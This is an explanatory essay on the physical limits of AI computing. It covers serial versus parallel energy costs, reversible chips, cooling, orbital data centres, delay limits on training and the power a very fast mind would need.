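The same formula makes a fast serial computer more expensive than a parallel one that finishes at the same time. Konopik and colleagues compared two ideal machines that each have to complete N operations within a total time 𝒯. The serial machine does them one after another, so each can take only 𝒯/N. The parallel machine has a processor for every operation, and each processor can use the whole of 𝒯. Their energies per operation are

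serial: kT ln 2 + aN/𝒯

parallel: kT ln 2 + a/𝒯

To solve a problem with twice as many operations in the same time, the serial machine has to run each operation twice as fast. Each operation then takes twice as much additional energy, so the total quadruples. On the parallel machine, the total only doubles. With a million times more energy, the parallel machine can solve a problem a million times larger in the same time, but the serial machine can solve one only a thousand times larger.

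A parallel machine can stay close to Landauer's limit however large the problem is, but only if 𝒯 is long. Halving 𝒯 doubles the energy it needs above that limit, too. The ideal version is also impractical because it uses a separate processor for each operation, so a trillion operations take a trillion processors.

Few programs are completely parallel. If a fraction s of the operations has to happen in sequence and the remaining fraction p can be shared out, the second term becomes

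(a/𝒯) × (s√N + √p)²

If a program has a million operations and 1% of them are serial, the bracket is (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.995)², or about 121. The extra energy that speed requires is therefore about 121 times that of a fully parallel program. For a fully serial program, it would be a million times as much. For very large programs the term grows as s²N, so even a small serial part eventually dominates. Coordinating the processors also takes operations, but Konopik and colleagues find that the parallel machine still uses less energy on large problems as long as this overhead grows more slowly than the number of processors to the power 1.5.

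Language models are only partly serial, because each token takes billions of multiplications that chips can do in parallel. A designer can therefore speed up a model by adding multipliers instead of running each one faster, until no more of the work can be done in parallel.

### Reversible computing

A computer that never erased anything would not be subject to Landauer's limit. The inputs of each gate would have to be recoverable from its outputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and outputs three. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the first two. Because the first two bits are unchanged, applying the gate again undoes the operation.

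A machine built this way soon fills its memory with intermediate results. Landauer thought this made the idea useless. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a way around the problem, as Quanta Magazine recounts. The machine runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the memory to its original state without erasing it. This takes twice as long, and later methods save time by using more memory.

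The extra memory needed to avoid erasing bits depends on the program. Demaine and colleagues studied a standard method for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of V points. The ordinary version needs memory for about V² numbers, while the fully reversible version needs V³, which for 1,000 points is a thousand times as much. They also give a partly reversible version of a related method based on a form of matrix multiplication. It uses no more memory than the ordinary version, apart from a constant factor, and erases fewer bits by a factor of about V. Such partly reversible programs are probably more realistic than ones that erase nothing.

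Reversible logic saves little by itself, because a chip loses far more energy by charging its wires than Landauer's principle demands. The circuits also have to recover that energy. Ordinary circuits connect a wire straight to the full supply voltage, which turns ½CV² into heat whatever the resistance. A reversible chip instead raises the voltage gradually, so that there is never much difference between the supply and the wire. Raising it evenly over a time t drives a steady current of CV/t. A current I through a resistance R produces I²R of heat per second, so over the whole ramp the heat is

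(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

This holds when t is much longer than RC, the wire's response time. If RC is 10 picoseconds and the ramp lasts a nanosecond, the loss is 1% of CV², compared with 50% for sudden switching. When the voltage comes down, the charge flows back to the power supply. The supply has to store this energy for the next operation, so it contains a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth as in a pendulum. Engineers call such slow, nearly lossless switching adiabatic.

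The loss per operation is inversely proportional to t, so it is proportional to the clock speed. At half the clock speed, each operation loses half as much energy and the chip does half as many operations per second, so its power falls to a quarter. Two chips at this speed do the work of the original at half its power. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the British start-up Vaire, says in an interview by von Hippel (2025), *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis*, that halving the clock speed cuts the "energy" by a factor of four. That is right for power, but the energy per operation only halves.

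Slowing down an ordinary chip saves energy only until the chip reaches its lowest workable voltage. A reversible chip could keep saving energy at much lower speeds, until leakage outweighed the savings. If its switching loss per operation is αf at clock speed f and it leaks a constant power P, it uses the least energy per operation at f = √(P/α).

Reversible computing therefore saves energy by giving up speed. It suits AI workloads with many copies or large batches, where more chips can make up for slower ones. It helps much less with a single chain of thought. Earley told Clarke, in *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*, that simple serial programs would probably see little or no benefit.

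At present prices, buying more chips to save electricity also costs more than it saves. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If a reversible chip had the same price and full-speed performance as an H100, an operator who bought two and ran them at half speed, instead of one at full speed, would save $1,500 in electricity but spend another $30,000 on the second chip. Buying the extra chip would make more sense if chips sold for close to what they cost to make, or if operators couldn't get more power at any ordinary price.

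### Vaire's test chip

Vaire, founded in London in 2021, has come closest to making a commercial reversible chip. In August 2025 it tested Ice River, which has both reversible logic and an on-board resonator. The chip used around 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, a Vaire scientist who has worked on reversible computing since the 1990s, says no earlier chip had combined the two, and that neither saves much energy without the other.

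Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives "energy-recovery factors" of 1.41 for an adder, a circuit that adds numbers, and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. If each factor is the energy an ordinary circuit uses divided by the energy Vaire's uses, the adder used 29% less energy, which matches the figure in Science News, and the array used 44% less. The chip ran at 500 MHz and was made with a 22-nanometre process, which is several generations old.

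The result fell somewhat short of Vaire's expectations. Before the chip arrived, the company's simulations had predicted that it would recycle 50% of its energy (Clarke, *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*). In May 2025 Vaire told Fortune that early tests of the chip's components showed it could halve the electricity used by many computations, but nobody outside the company had yet verified the claim (Kahn, 2025). A 30% saving on one adder also doesn't mean that an AI chip would save 30%, because an AI chip has to move data and read memory as well.

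Vaire's long-term target is a chip that uses 4,000 times less energy than an ordinary circuit, which would mean recovering about 99.975% of the energy. Earley has said that this is possible in principle over the next 10 to 15 years, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted by Boing Boing (2025). Vaire expects 99.97% recovery from a future resonator with tiny vibrating mechanical parts. But energy is also lost to the wires' resistance and the transistors' leakage, and those losses would have to be just as small. Any ordinary circuits left on the chip would limit the gain too. If circuits that don't recycle energy accounted for 1% of the chip's original energy use, the whole chip could improve at most a hundredfold.

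Engineers outside Vaire are interested but cautious. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still faced a challenge. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University, expects the technology to take a long time to spread, because adiabatic circuits are slow and using more of them to compensate raises the cost.

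Vaire has announced no better measurement since. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's chips as proofs of concept in April 2026. The 2026 press coverage that Vaire lists on its website, which runs to September, includes no new chip result. The company had planned to bring a product to market in 2027 or 2028. To meet that schedule, it has to move from single circuits to a whole processor, and recover a much larger part of the energy, in a year or two.

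### The quantum limit on speed

Quantum mechanics sets another limit, which concerns the energy that a computer holds and not the energy that it turns into heat. The physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible level, needs a time of at least

πħ/2E

to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from the one it was in. Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or 1.05e-34 joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is such a change, so a computer can do at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second. For each joule it holds, that is 6e33 per second.

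Lloyd applied this bound to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop". If all its mass were available as energy, E = mc² would give it 9e16 joules, enough for 5.4e50 operations per second. Running operations in parallel can reduce the heat of fast erasure, but it doesn't raise this limit. Dividing the energy among a thousand gates makes each a thousand times slower, so the total rate stays the same.

Today's chips operate far below the bound, even without counting the energy in their mass. At 700 W and 1.83 GHz, an H100 uses about 4e-7 joules per clock tick. That much energy, held in its circuits, would allow 2e27 elementary operations per second, over 100 million times the combined switching rate of its transistors. The gap exists because a chip stores each bit in many electrons, which makes it reliable and possible to manufacture. Lloyd notes that some small quantum computers, which store each bit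 in a single atomic nucleus, already flip their bits as fast as the bound allows for the energy involved, though they are slow because that energy is tiny.

Heat could limit a machine before it reaches the bound. A bit with only the Landauer energy, 2.9e-21 joules, could in theory flip 17 trillion times per second, about 10,000 times the clock rate of an H100. Near that rate, a chip with billions of transistors would have a serious cooling problem even if each erasure released only kT ln 2. Erasing each of 8 billion bits 17 trillion times per second would produce about 400 W of heat at that energy, and between 4 and 140 kW at the energies that Ho and colleagues consider realistic for a transistor switch.

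Lloyd's laptop would be far hotter, with its memory a plasma at about 600 million kelvin. Even if it made fewer than one error per 10 billion operations, correcting the errors would take 4e26 W, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd concludes that such a computer would have to run below its maximum speed.

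## How do heat and signal delay limit the size of a fast machine?

No signal travels faster than light, so the parts of a machine have to be close together to exchange results quickly. But heat leaves through surfaces, so a machine that draws a lot of power needs a large surface area to shed the heat. Designers therefore have to trade speed against power.

### The delay rule

Suppose that the two ends of a machine have to exchange a question and an answer f times per second. Light must then cross the machine twice in a time of 1/f, so the machine can be at most

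c/2f

across, where c is the speed of light, 3e8 metres per second. The last column of the table gives the power of a sphere of this size if its cooling removes 100 W through every square centimetre of surface.

| Round trips per second | Largest size | Largest power at 100 W/cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1 kHz) | 150 km | 7e16 W |
| 1 million (1 MHz) | 150 m | 71 GW |
| 1 billion (1 GHz) | 15 cm | 71 kW |

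A machine that makes ten times as many round trips per second can be only a tenth as wide, so it has a hundredth of the surface area and can use only a hundredth of the power. At 1 GHz, the limit is about the power of 100 H100s.

Engineers can do better than the figures in the last column by pumping coolant through the machine. Water flowing at one metre per second and warming by 20 °C carries away 8,400 W per square centimetre of channel cross-section. But the area available for channels also grows only with the square of the machine's width, so the trade-off remains. Lloyd finds a similar division in his study of physical limits, where compact computers suit serial work and computers that spread their energy over a large volume suit parallel work.

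Today's AI machines are far from the speed-of-light limit. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in empty space, which shrinks every size in the table by a third. The rest of the network adds far more delay, because switches have to read and route each message, and software has to start each transfer and check that it arrived. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, put the delay of a single message over InfiniBand, a fast network for supercomputers, at about 1 microsecond. Combining results across the eight GPUs of one server takes about 10 microseconds. Light travels 3 km in that time, and the server is less than a metre long. Engineers could therefore make networks hundreds of times faster before distance became the main obstacle. These network delays already limit how quickly a language model generates tokens.

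### Getting heat out of a chip

The H100 gives off 700 W from 814 square millimetres of silicon, a heat flux of 86 W/cm². That is around ten times the heat flux of a kitchen hotplate, and the chip has to stay much cooler. GPUs slow themselves down at around 83 to 85 °C, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). Rubin gives off up to 2,300 W from two large pieces of silicon, or roughly 140 W/cm².

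| Cooling method | Heat flux | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Air, with a finned heat sink | 86 W/cm² | H100 servers in normal use |
| Immersion, liquid boiling on a plain surface | about 15 to 20 W/cm² | Laboratory tests with fluorocarbons |
| Cold plate | about 140 W/cm² | Rubin at its highest reported rating |
| Channels etched in silicon | 790 W/cm² | Stanford, 1981 |
| Channels etched under each device | over 1,700 W/cm² | EPFL, Switzerland, 2020 |

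Air cools chips surprisingly well because the heat sink's metal fins spread each chip's heat over a much larger area. But the fins take up a lot of room, and NVIDIA's air-cooled server for eight H100s is about 36 cm tall.

In immersion cooling, operators sink whole servers in a tank of liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. If the liquid boils on the chip, it absorbs a lot of heat, but above a certain heat flux the bubbles merge into a layer of vapour that insulates the surface. For common fluorocarbons this happens well below the H100's 86 W/cm², so the chip needs a metal lid that spreads the heat over several times the chip's area.

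A cold plate is a metal block with liquid flowing through it, pressed against the chip. Heat has to cross the chip's lid and a layer of paste before it reaches the liquid. Etching channels for the liquid into the back of the chip removes these barriers. David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease at Stanford first showed how much this helps. Their water channels, about 50 micrometres wide, removed 790 W/cm² while the chip's temperature rose by 71 °C. With coolant at 45 °C and a chip limit of 85 °C, the chip could be only 40 °C hotter than the coolant, and the same channels would remove about 440 W/cm², which is still three times Rubin's flux.

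The EPFL team cooled a small power-electronics device, so its result is a poor guide to what a large AI chip could do. Microsoft tested etched channels for AI chips in 2025 and reported that they removed up to three times as much heat as cold plates. The main difficulty is manufacturing, because narrow channels clog easily, weaken the silicon and can leak. Heat flux probably won't stop chips from drawing several times as much power as they do now.

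### Stacked chips and whole wafers

Stacking chips shortens the distance between their parts. A million circuit blocks form a square 1,000 blocks wide when laid flat, but a cube only 100 blocks wide when stacked. Signals in the cube have a tenth as far to travel along each side, but all the heat has to leave through a top face with a hundredth of the square's area.

The chips at the bottom of a stack get hottest, because their heat has to pass through everything above them. If four chips with the H100's heat flux were stacked with 20 micrometres of ordinary polymer adhesive between them (conductivity 1 W per metre per kelvin), the heat from one chip would create a temperature difference of 17 °C across a layer of adhesive. The lowest layer would carry one chip's heat, the next two chips' and the top one three chips', so the bottom chip would be 17 × (1 + 2 + 3), or about 100 °C, hotter than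 the top one. Bonding the chips with metal would greatly reduce this difference, but the total flux at the top would still be 344 W/cm². Manufacturers do stack memory chips, which give off much less heat per layer.

A wafer-sized chip reduces signal delay without concentrating heat more densely. Cerebras's WSE-3 is 21.5 cm on each side and has as much silicon as 57 H100s. It uses 25 kW, or 54 W/cm², which is less per unit area than an H100. Messages between neighbouring parts travel along wires in the silicon, while 57 separate H100s would fill eight servers and need a network to connect them. Because the wafer is flat, its cooling area grows in proportion to its computing power. But its width grows too, so a machine of many wafers needs network links again.

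### Racks

The conflict also appears in racks, the cabinets that hold a data centre's servers. A rack of four H100 servers draws about 40 kW. NVIDIA's GB200 rack, with 72 GPUs, draws about 120 kW. The 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack could draw 2,300 W each, or 166 kW before counting the rack's other parts. In 2025 NVIDIA announced Kyber, a later rack designed to draw 600 kW.

An operator could avoid this concentration of heat by putting fewer chips in each rack. NVIDIA packs the chips together because they exchange data over copper cables, which work at these data rates only over a metre or two. Optical cables reach much further but need extra electronics at both ends. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in 2024 that using optical cables would have added about 20 kW to the GB200 rack's power draw.

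At these powers, air would have to move unreasonably fast to carry the heat away. If air warms by 15 °C, each cubic metre removes 18 kilojoules. Cooling 166 kW would take more than 9 cubic metres per second, a wind of about 7 metres per second through the front of the rack. Water that warms by 10 °C could remove the same heat at a flow of 4 litres per second. This is why NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks use liquid cooling.

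### The site and the planet

Liquid cooling moves heat out of the rack, but the site still has to release it outdoors. Forethought reports that Google and Meta, which run some of the most efficient sites, use 7 to 10% of their electricity for cooling. A typical site that matched them could run slightly more chips on the same power supply, but cooling already uses too small a share of the electricity for further savings to change the totals much.

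Many operators can reduce this electricity use by evaporating water. Each litre absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so a site that relied entirely on evaporation would use 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of heat. At 1 GW, that is about 36 million litres a day, roughly what 100,000 Americans use at home. Chillers, which work like refrigerators, avoid this water use but consume about one joule of electricity for every four or five joules of heat they move.

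Warmer coolant can avoid most of the need for evaporation and chillers. NVIDIA designed Vera Rubin for water that enters at 45 °C, which is hotter than the outdoor air almost everywhere, so fans can cool the water without either. But warmer water leaves a smaller temperature difference for moving heat out of the chip.

AI's waste heat is negligible for the planet as a whole. Earth absorbs about 1.2e17 W of sunlight, and all the world's data centres draw 55 GW on average, less than a two-millionth of that. To warm the surface by about 0.7 °C before any feedbacks, waste heat would have to reach 1% of the absorbed sunlight, or 1.2e15 W. This is 22,000 times what data centres use now, and they would take 64 years to reach it even if they kept growing by 17% a year, as they did in 2025. With solar power, they could use more than this for the same warming, because the ground would have absorbed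 much of the same sunlight anyway. Carbon dioxide from gas-fired power stations warms the planet far more than the heat from the computers they supply.

### Data centres in orbit

A satellite has no air or water around it, so it has to radiate all its heat as infrared light. A perfect emitter at temperature T radiates σT⁴ per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/(m²·K⁴). At 300 K that is 459 W, or 919 W for a panel that radiates from both sides. Radiating 1 GW would take 1.09 km² of perfect two-sided panel, or about 1.2 km² of a real one that emits 90% as much. Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, cites 13,000 square feet per megawatt, which is also about 1.2 km² per gigawatt.

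The calculation leaves out absorbed sunlight. Full sun in orbit delivers about 1,360 W per square metre, so a white radiator panel that absorbs 15% of it takes in about 200 W per square metre. Designers can avoid most of this by turning the panel's edge to the Sun. Running the radiators hotter would also reduce the area needed, to 0.8 km² at 60 °C, the warmest coolant temperature that Forethought considers practical. The solar panels would need nearly 3 km² at 25% efficiency, which is more than the radiators.

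The weight of the radiators matters more than their area. Those on the International Space Station, designed in the 1990s, shed about 13 W per kilogram, so shedding 1 GW would take 77,000 tonnes. Forethought estimates that carbon-fibre panels could reach 170 to 360 W per kilogram, which would cut the weight to between 2,800 and 5,900 tonnes. It concludes that cooling in orbit might cost less than on Earth, but nobody has flown radiators this light at the necessary scale.

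Companies have already launched small tests of computing in orbit. In 2025, the start-up Starcloud launched a 60 kg satellite carrying an H100 chip, which has answered queries using Google's small language model Gemma, according to BGR's *The Physics Challenges Holding Back Orbital Data Centers*. A Chinese constellation of 12 satellites has run Alibaba's Qwen3. UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Google launched a test satellite for its Project Suncatcher in October 2026 and that Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin has applied to operate up to 51,600 computing satellites.

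SpaceX has by far the largest plan. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved its Starmind constellation of up to a million satellites (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, 2026). A week later NVIDIA announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer that SpaceX will build into the satellites (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026). The design that SpaceX showed in June had a power of 150 kW per satellite (Tech Times, *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling*, 2026), but the average is now given as 175 kW (Heffernan, *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, 2026). A million of these would draw 175 GW, three times as much as all of today's data centres.

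A system of that size is still very far from operating. The FCC's decision covers backup radio links and doesn't settle how SpaceX will dispose of satellites above 600 km, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. SpaceX has until November 2033 to deploy its first satellite and until 2040 to complete the constellation. In its filing to investors, the company said it could begin as early as 2028 and aimed for more than 100 kW of computing per tonne, but warned that the technology was unproven and might never be commercially viable. The weight target looks difficult because radiators that shed 175 W per kilogram would make up 57% of the satellite's mass, leaving 43% for the chips, solar panels and everything else.

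The cost of an orbital data centre depends mainly on the price of launches, now about $1,500 per kilogram. Forethought estimates that a 1 GW orbital data centre would cost $35.0 billion over five years if launches cost $100 per kilogram, and $48.2 billion at $250 per kilogram, compared with $37.6 billion for a site connected to the grid. Andrew McCalip of the space company Varda, cited in TechTarget's *When orbital AI data centers become business reality*, estimates $51.1 billion for orbit and $15.9 billion for the ground. His ground figure is lower than Forethought's allowance for computing hardware alone, so he probably leaves out the chips. Google's researchers calculated in June 2026 that power in orbit costs about $14,700 per kilowatt per year, compared with $570 to $3,000 in the United States, but that it could fall to $810 if launches cost $200 per kilogram.

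Launches can become that cheap only if SpaceX can reuse its Starship rocket many times. In November 2026 SpaceX caught the upper stage returning from orbit for the first time, but the booster exploded. Current US approvals allow only 145 Starship launches a year, enough for about 0.5 GW of computing by Forethought's estimate. Even at 100 kW per tonne, those launches would carry only about 2.2 GW.

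Nobody can replace a broken chip in orbit. Forethought calculates that a satellite would lose 38% of its computing power in five years if its chips failed at the same rate as those in Meta's H100 cluster, about 9% a year. Links between satellites are also slow. Commercial laser links carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometres, while a single A100 can exchange 4,800 gigabits per second with its neighbours in a server. Google hopes to reach 1,000 to 2,000 by flying its satellites within about a kilometre of each other. Until links improve, orbital data centres will be much better suited to inference than to large training runs. By the delay rule, a constellation that surrounds the Earth could complete only about seven round trips per second between opposite sides, so it would work as many separate machines rather than one fast one.

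Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to reject Starmind, partly because of the risk of collisions and failed disposals. Only about 17,000 working satellites are in orbit now, and debris from one collision can cause others. The astronomers expect the satellites to be extremely bright and to interfere with telescopes through radio emissions and waste heat, according to KSL's *US authorizes SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centers*. They also warn of air pollution from so many launches and re-entries.

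### The delay limit on training

Signal delay also limits how much computation a developer can fit into one training run. The chips update the model's weights after each batch of text, and the next batch can't start until the update is finished. Within each batch, the chips must go through the model's layers in order, first forwards and then backwards. Extra chips can share the work of each step, but they don't reduce the number of steps.

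Erdil and Schneider-Joseph turn this into a minimum training time:

t = (D/b) × 4L × t_L

D is the number of tokens in the training text and b is the number in each batch, so D/b is the number of batches. L is the number of layers, each with two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The delay t_L is the shortest time for one multiplication and the communication that follows it. The paper's estimate for this delay is 9 microseconds.

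With 100 layers, a batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. In three months the chips can process about 2.2 billion batches of 4 million tokens each, or 8.8e15 tokens. A common rule is to train a model on about 20 tokens per weight, which gives a model with 440 trillion weights. Training it takes about 2e31 FLOP. Under these assumptions, adding more chips would not allow a larger run in three months.

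Training slows well before this point because the chips spend more and more time moving data. For H100s on standard networks, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that efficiency starts to fall at about 2e28 FLOP, or 7e28 for mixtures of experts. Beyond that, eight times as many chips might do only four times as much work, so the run would need about twice as much energy if the chips drew the same power throughout. Once delay is the bottleneck, more chips use more power without making the run faster.

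The largest training runs of 2024 used about 5e25 FLOP, and the authors assumed growth of 4.2 times a year. If that growth has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 use near 1e27 FLOP, about a factor of 20 below the point where H100s would lose efficiency. Connecting every H100 at the speed of the links inside a server would raise that point to 4e29 FLOP, and cutting all delays tenfold as well would raise it to 5e31. NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks partly do this by extending the fast links from 8 chips to 72.

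Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the hard limit is between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP. It allowed nine months of training and batches of 60 million tokens, but assumed longer delays because messages between servers pass through several levels of switches. In one of its examples, a cluster of 300 million H100s takes 50 microseconds per multiplication and reaches 7e30 FLOP. At Epoch's figure of 1,700 W per H100, including the rest of the site, that cluster would draw 510 GW, more than the average of 477 GW that the United States generated in 2023. More efficient chips would need less, but a developer would probably run short of power or chips long before reaching the delay limit.

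Both estimates depend heavily on batch size. The largest possible run grows with the square of b/L, so batches ten times as large would allow a hundred times as much computation. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how the weights should change, but once that estimate is accurate enough, adding more text hardly improves the update. Good models benefit from larger batches than poor ones do, but researchers disagree about how quickly the useful size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of the training computation, and cite a study that found something closer to the cube root.

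Wider models with fewer layers would also help, though it's unclear how far developers can take this without making the models worse. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's most optimistic case, the delay limit rises to 3e36 FLOP, and a run of that size would take more energy than the world uses in a year.

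## How much power would an AI thinking thousands of times faster than a person need?

If a thought takes the same energy at any speed, a mind that runs a thousand times faster draws a thousand times the power. The figure in watts depends on how much power a machine needs to think at human speed, and on how far it can speed up before the energy per thought starts to rise. Estimates of the power needed at human speed range from a few watts to over ten trillion watts.

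### Bostrom's and Hanson's fast minds

Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a machine that can do whatever a person can, only much faster. His simplest example is an emulation, a working software copy of a particular human brain. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom as saying that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. That arithmetic is right, since a thousand years divided by a million is just under nine hours, but Bostrom doesn't mention power in the passage.

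In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by brain emulations, or "ems". He argues that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, probably up to at least a million times human speed, because the brain works in parallel. If each processor emulates a thousand neurons in turn, the operator can double the em's speed by installing twice as many processors and giving each one 500 neurons. Every processor keeps its old clock speed and voltage, so the energy per step stays the same.

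Speed can rise at nearly proportional cost only until the work can't be divided any further. Hanson's chapter *Scales* calls the highest speed within this range the "top cheap" speed. A real neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest known circuits in 2010 switched in about 1.5 picoseconds. A program that emulated one firing in 10,000 such switches would finish in 15 nanoseconds, more than a million times faster than the neuron. Hanson adds that energy and cooling must be cheap enough to use such circuits, which is a demanding condition. At the H100's 1.83 GHz, 10,000 clock ticks take 5.5 microseconds, and the speed-up falls to about 3,700.

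Hanson expects ems to end up on reversible hardware, where the energy per operation rises in proportion to speed. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, works out how fast an operator should run it. If each processor costs p and the energy and cooling for running it at speed s cost qs², the cost per unit of work is

p/s + qs

The cost per unit of work is smallest when p = qs², which means the operator spends as much on energy and cooling as on hardware. Running the same processors at twice that speed would raise the cost by 25%, but adding processors at the original speed wouldn't raise it, so Hanson's proportional rule also holds on this hardware.

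### The brain's 20 watts

The brain draws about 20 W, although some authors use 10 or 12 W. Demanding tasks raise its energy use by only 5% over rest, or about 1 W, according to a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, described in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025). Like a GPU, the brain uses much of its power to stay ready for work. Holding neurons and their supporting cells at their resting voltage takes 38% of its energy, and spikes take about 13%, according to a study cited in Sandberg's *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016).

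To estimate how much power a machine would need, we also need to know how much computation the brain does. Joseph Carlsmith, in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, put the amount needed to match the brain at 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, with 1e15 as a central value. One of his methods counts the signals that arrive at synapses, the connections between neurons. Between 1e13 and 1e15 arrive each second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each.

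Other assumptions give very different answers. Sandberg was replying to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who claimed in 2015 that a computer with the brain's capability would need over 10 TW (10 trillion watts), and that chips would take about 120 years to close the gap with the brain. Sandberg put the average for the world's computers at 25 nanojoules per operation. At that rate, 10 TW would support 4e20 operations per second, which is more than most estimates for the brain. The average includes many old and unsuitable machines. GPUs of one model that Sandberg mentions could have done the same work on 16 GW, and H100s could do it on 290 MW.

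Thermodynamics hardly narrows the range. At body temperature, Landauer's limit allows 20 W to erase at most 6.7e21 bits per second. Sandberg gets 1.6e22 because he uses a value for the limit that is less than half the correct one. He also cites a model in which each spike loses about one bit. The whole brain would then lose 1e11 bits per second, and erasing them at the limit would take less than a billionth of a watt.

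Sandberg's main argument is that an AI doesn't have to think the way the brain does. A detailed model of a neuron takes about 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond, while a simplified one that behaves much the same takes 13. The savings are larger when the machine doesn't simulate neurons at all. Sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour, during which the brain uses 72,000 joules. A computer sorts the list in microseconds, and even a 100 W processor that took 100 microseconds would use only 0.01 joules. Nobody knows how much of people's slow, deliberate thought has a shortcut like this, so the brain's computation is a better guide to how much would be enough for an AI than to the minimum it would need.

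### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that evolution has already brought the brain close to the physical limit of energy efficiency. If he is right, the brain's 20 W is about the least that a brain-like machine could use at human speed. Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain uses about a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires, because a neuron has to pump thousands of ions across its membrane after every spike.

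Cannell answers that Landauer's limit is the wrong standard, because at that energy a bit is as likely to be wrong as right. A reliable bit takes about one electronvolt (1.6e-19 joules), some 55 times as much. He estimates that an ordinary wire loses up to one electronvolt per bit for every nanometre of its length. He also treats a synapse as an analogue multiplier, which has to move about 100,000 charged particles for the signal to stand out from the noise at 8-bit precision. He concludes that the brain's synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 W and its wiring about the same. He takes the brain's total power to be 10 W, so by his estimate its energy efficiency is within roughly a factor of ten of the best possible for a machine of its size.

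*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes this, as do other critics. Thermodynamics sets no minimum on the energy needed to move a bit, so the energy lost in a wire depends on how people or evolution built it. A smaller or superconducting machine could lose less. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. He said some biological systems use gradients involving billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, leaned the other way in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). He presumed that evolution had heavily optimised the brain's energy use because the brain needs so much energy, but this reasoning doesn't yield a figure.

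The two sides are mostly talking about different limits. Cannell's claim covers computers that erase bits and use ordinary wires, and the critics are right that physics permits other kinds. Even ordinary computers seem to have some room to become more efficient. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit for silicon chips, 1e15 four-bit operations per second would take 0.2 W, a hundredth of the brain's power. They chose four bits partly because it matches existing estimates of the brain's precision. But their figure leaves out memory and long wires, which Cannell thinks must use much of the energy.

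This dispute matters less for a fast mind than its intensity suggests. Cannell assumes that power use rises in proportion to speed, so the efficient 10 W brain he describes would draw 10 kW at a thousand times its normal speed and 10 MW at a million times. If he is right, these figures can't fall much without reversible computing, but 10 kW is less than half the power one Cerebras wafer uses today.

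### An estimate from the brain's computation

An H100 does about 1e15 FLOP/s on 700 W, so it does as much arithmetic as one brain at Carlsmith's central value for the brain. Multiplying by the speed-up gives the second column of the table. The third column uses the two ends of Carlsmith's range, and the last column assumes chips at the central limit for 16-bit arithmetic, which are 207 times as efficient as the H100.

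| Speed, human = 1 | H100s, 1e15 FLOP/s | H100s, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s | Limit for ordinary chips, 1e15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 W | 7 W to 70 kW | 3.4 W |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 7 kW to 70 MW | 3.4 kW |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 70 kW to 700 MW | 34 kW |
| 1,000,000 | 0.7 GW | 7 MW to 70 GW | 3.4 MW |

At the central value, a thousandfold speed-up needs less than a hundredth of the power of the largest AI sites, and a millionfold speed-up needs most of the power of one such site. At the high end, a mind running a million times faster than a person would draw more power than all the world's data centres do now. Newer chips already improve on the figures in the second column if four-bit precision is enough. At that precision, Rubin performs 1.5e13 FLOP per joule, which would reduce the power needed to 67 W at human speed and 67 MW at a million times human speed.

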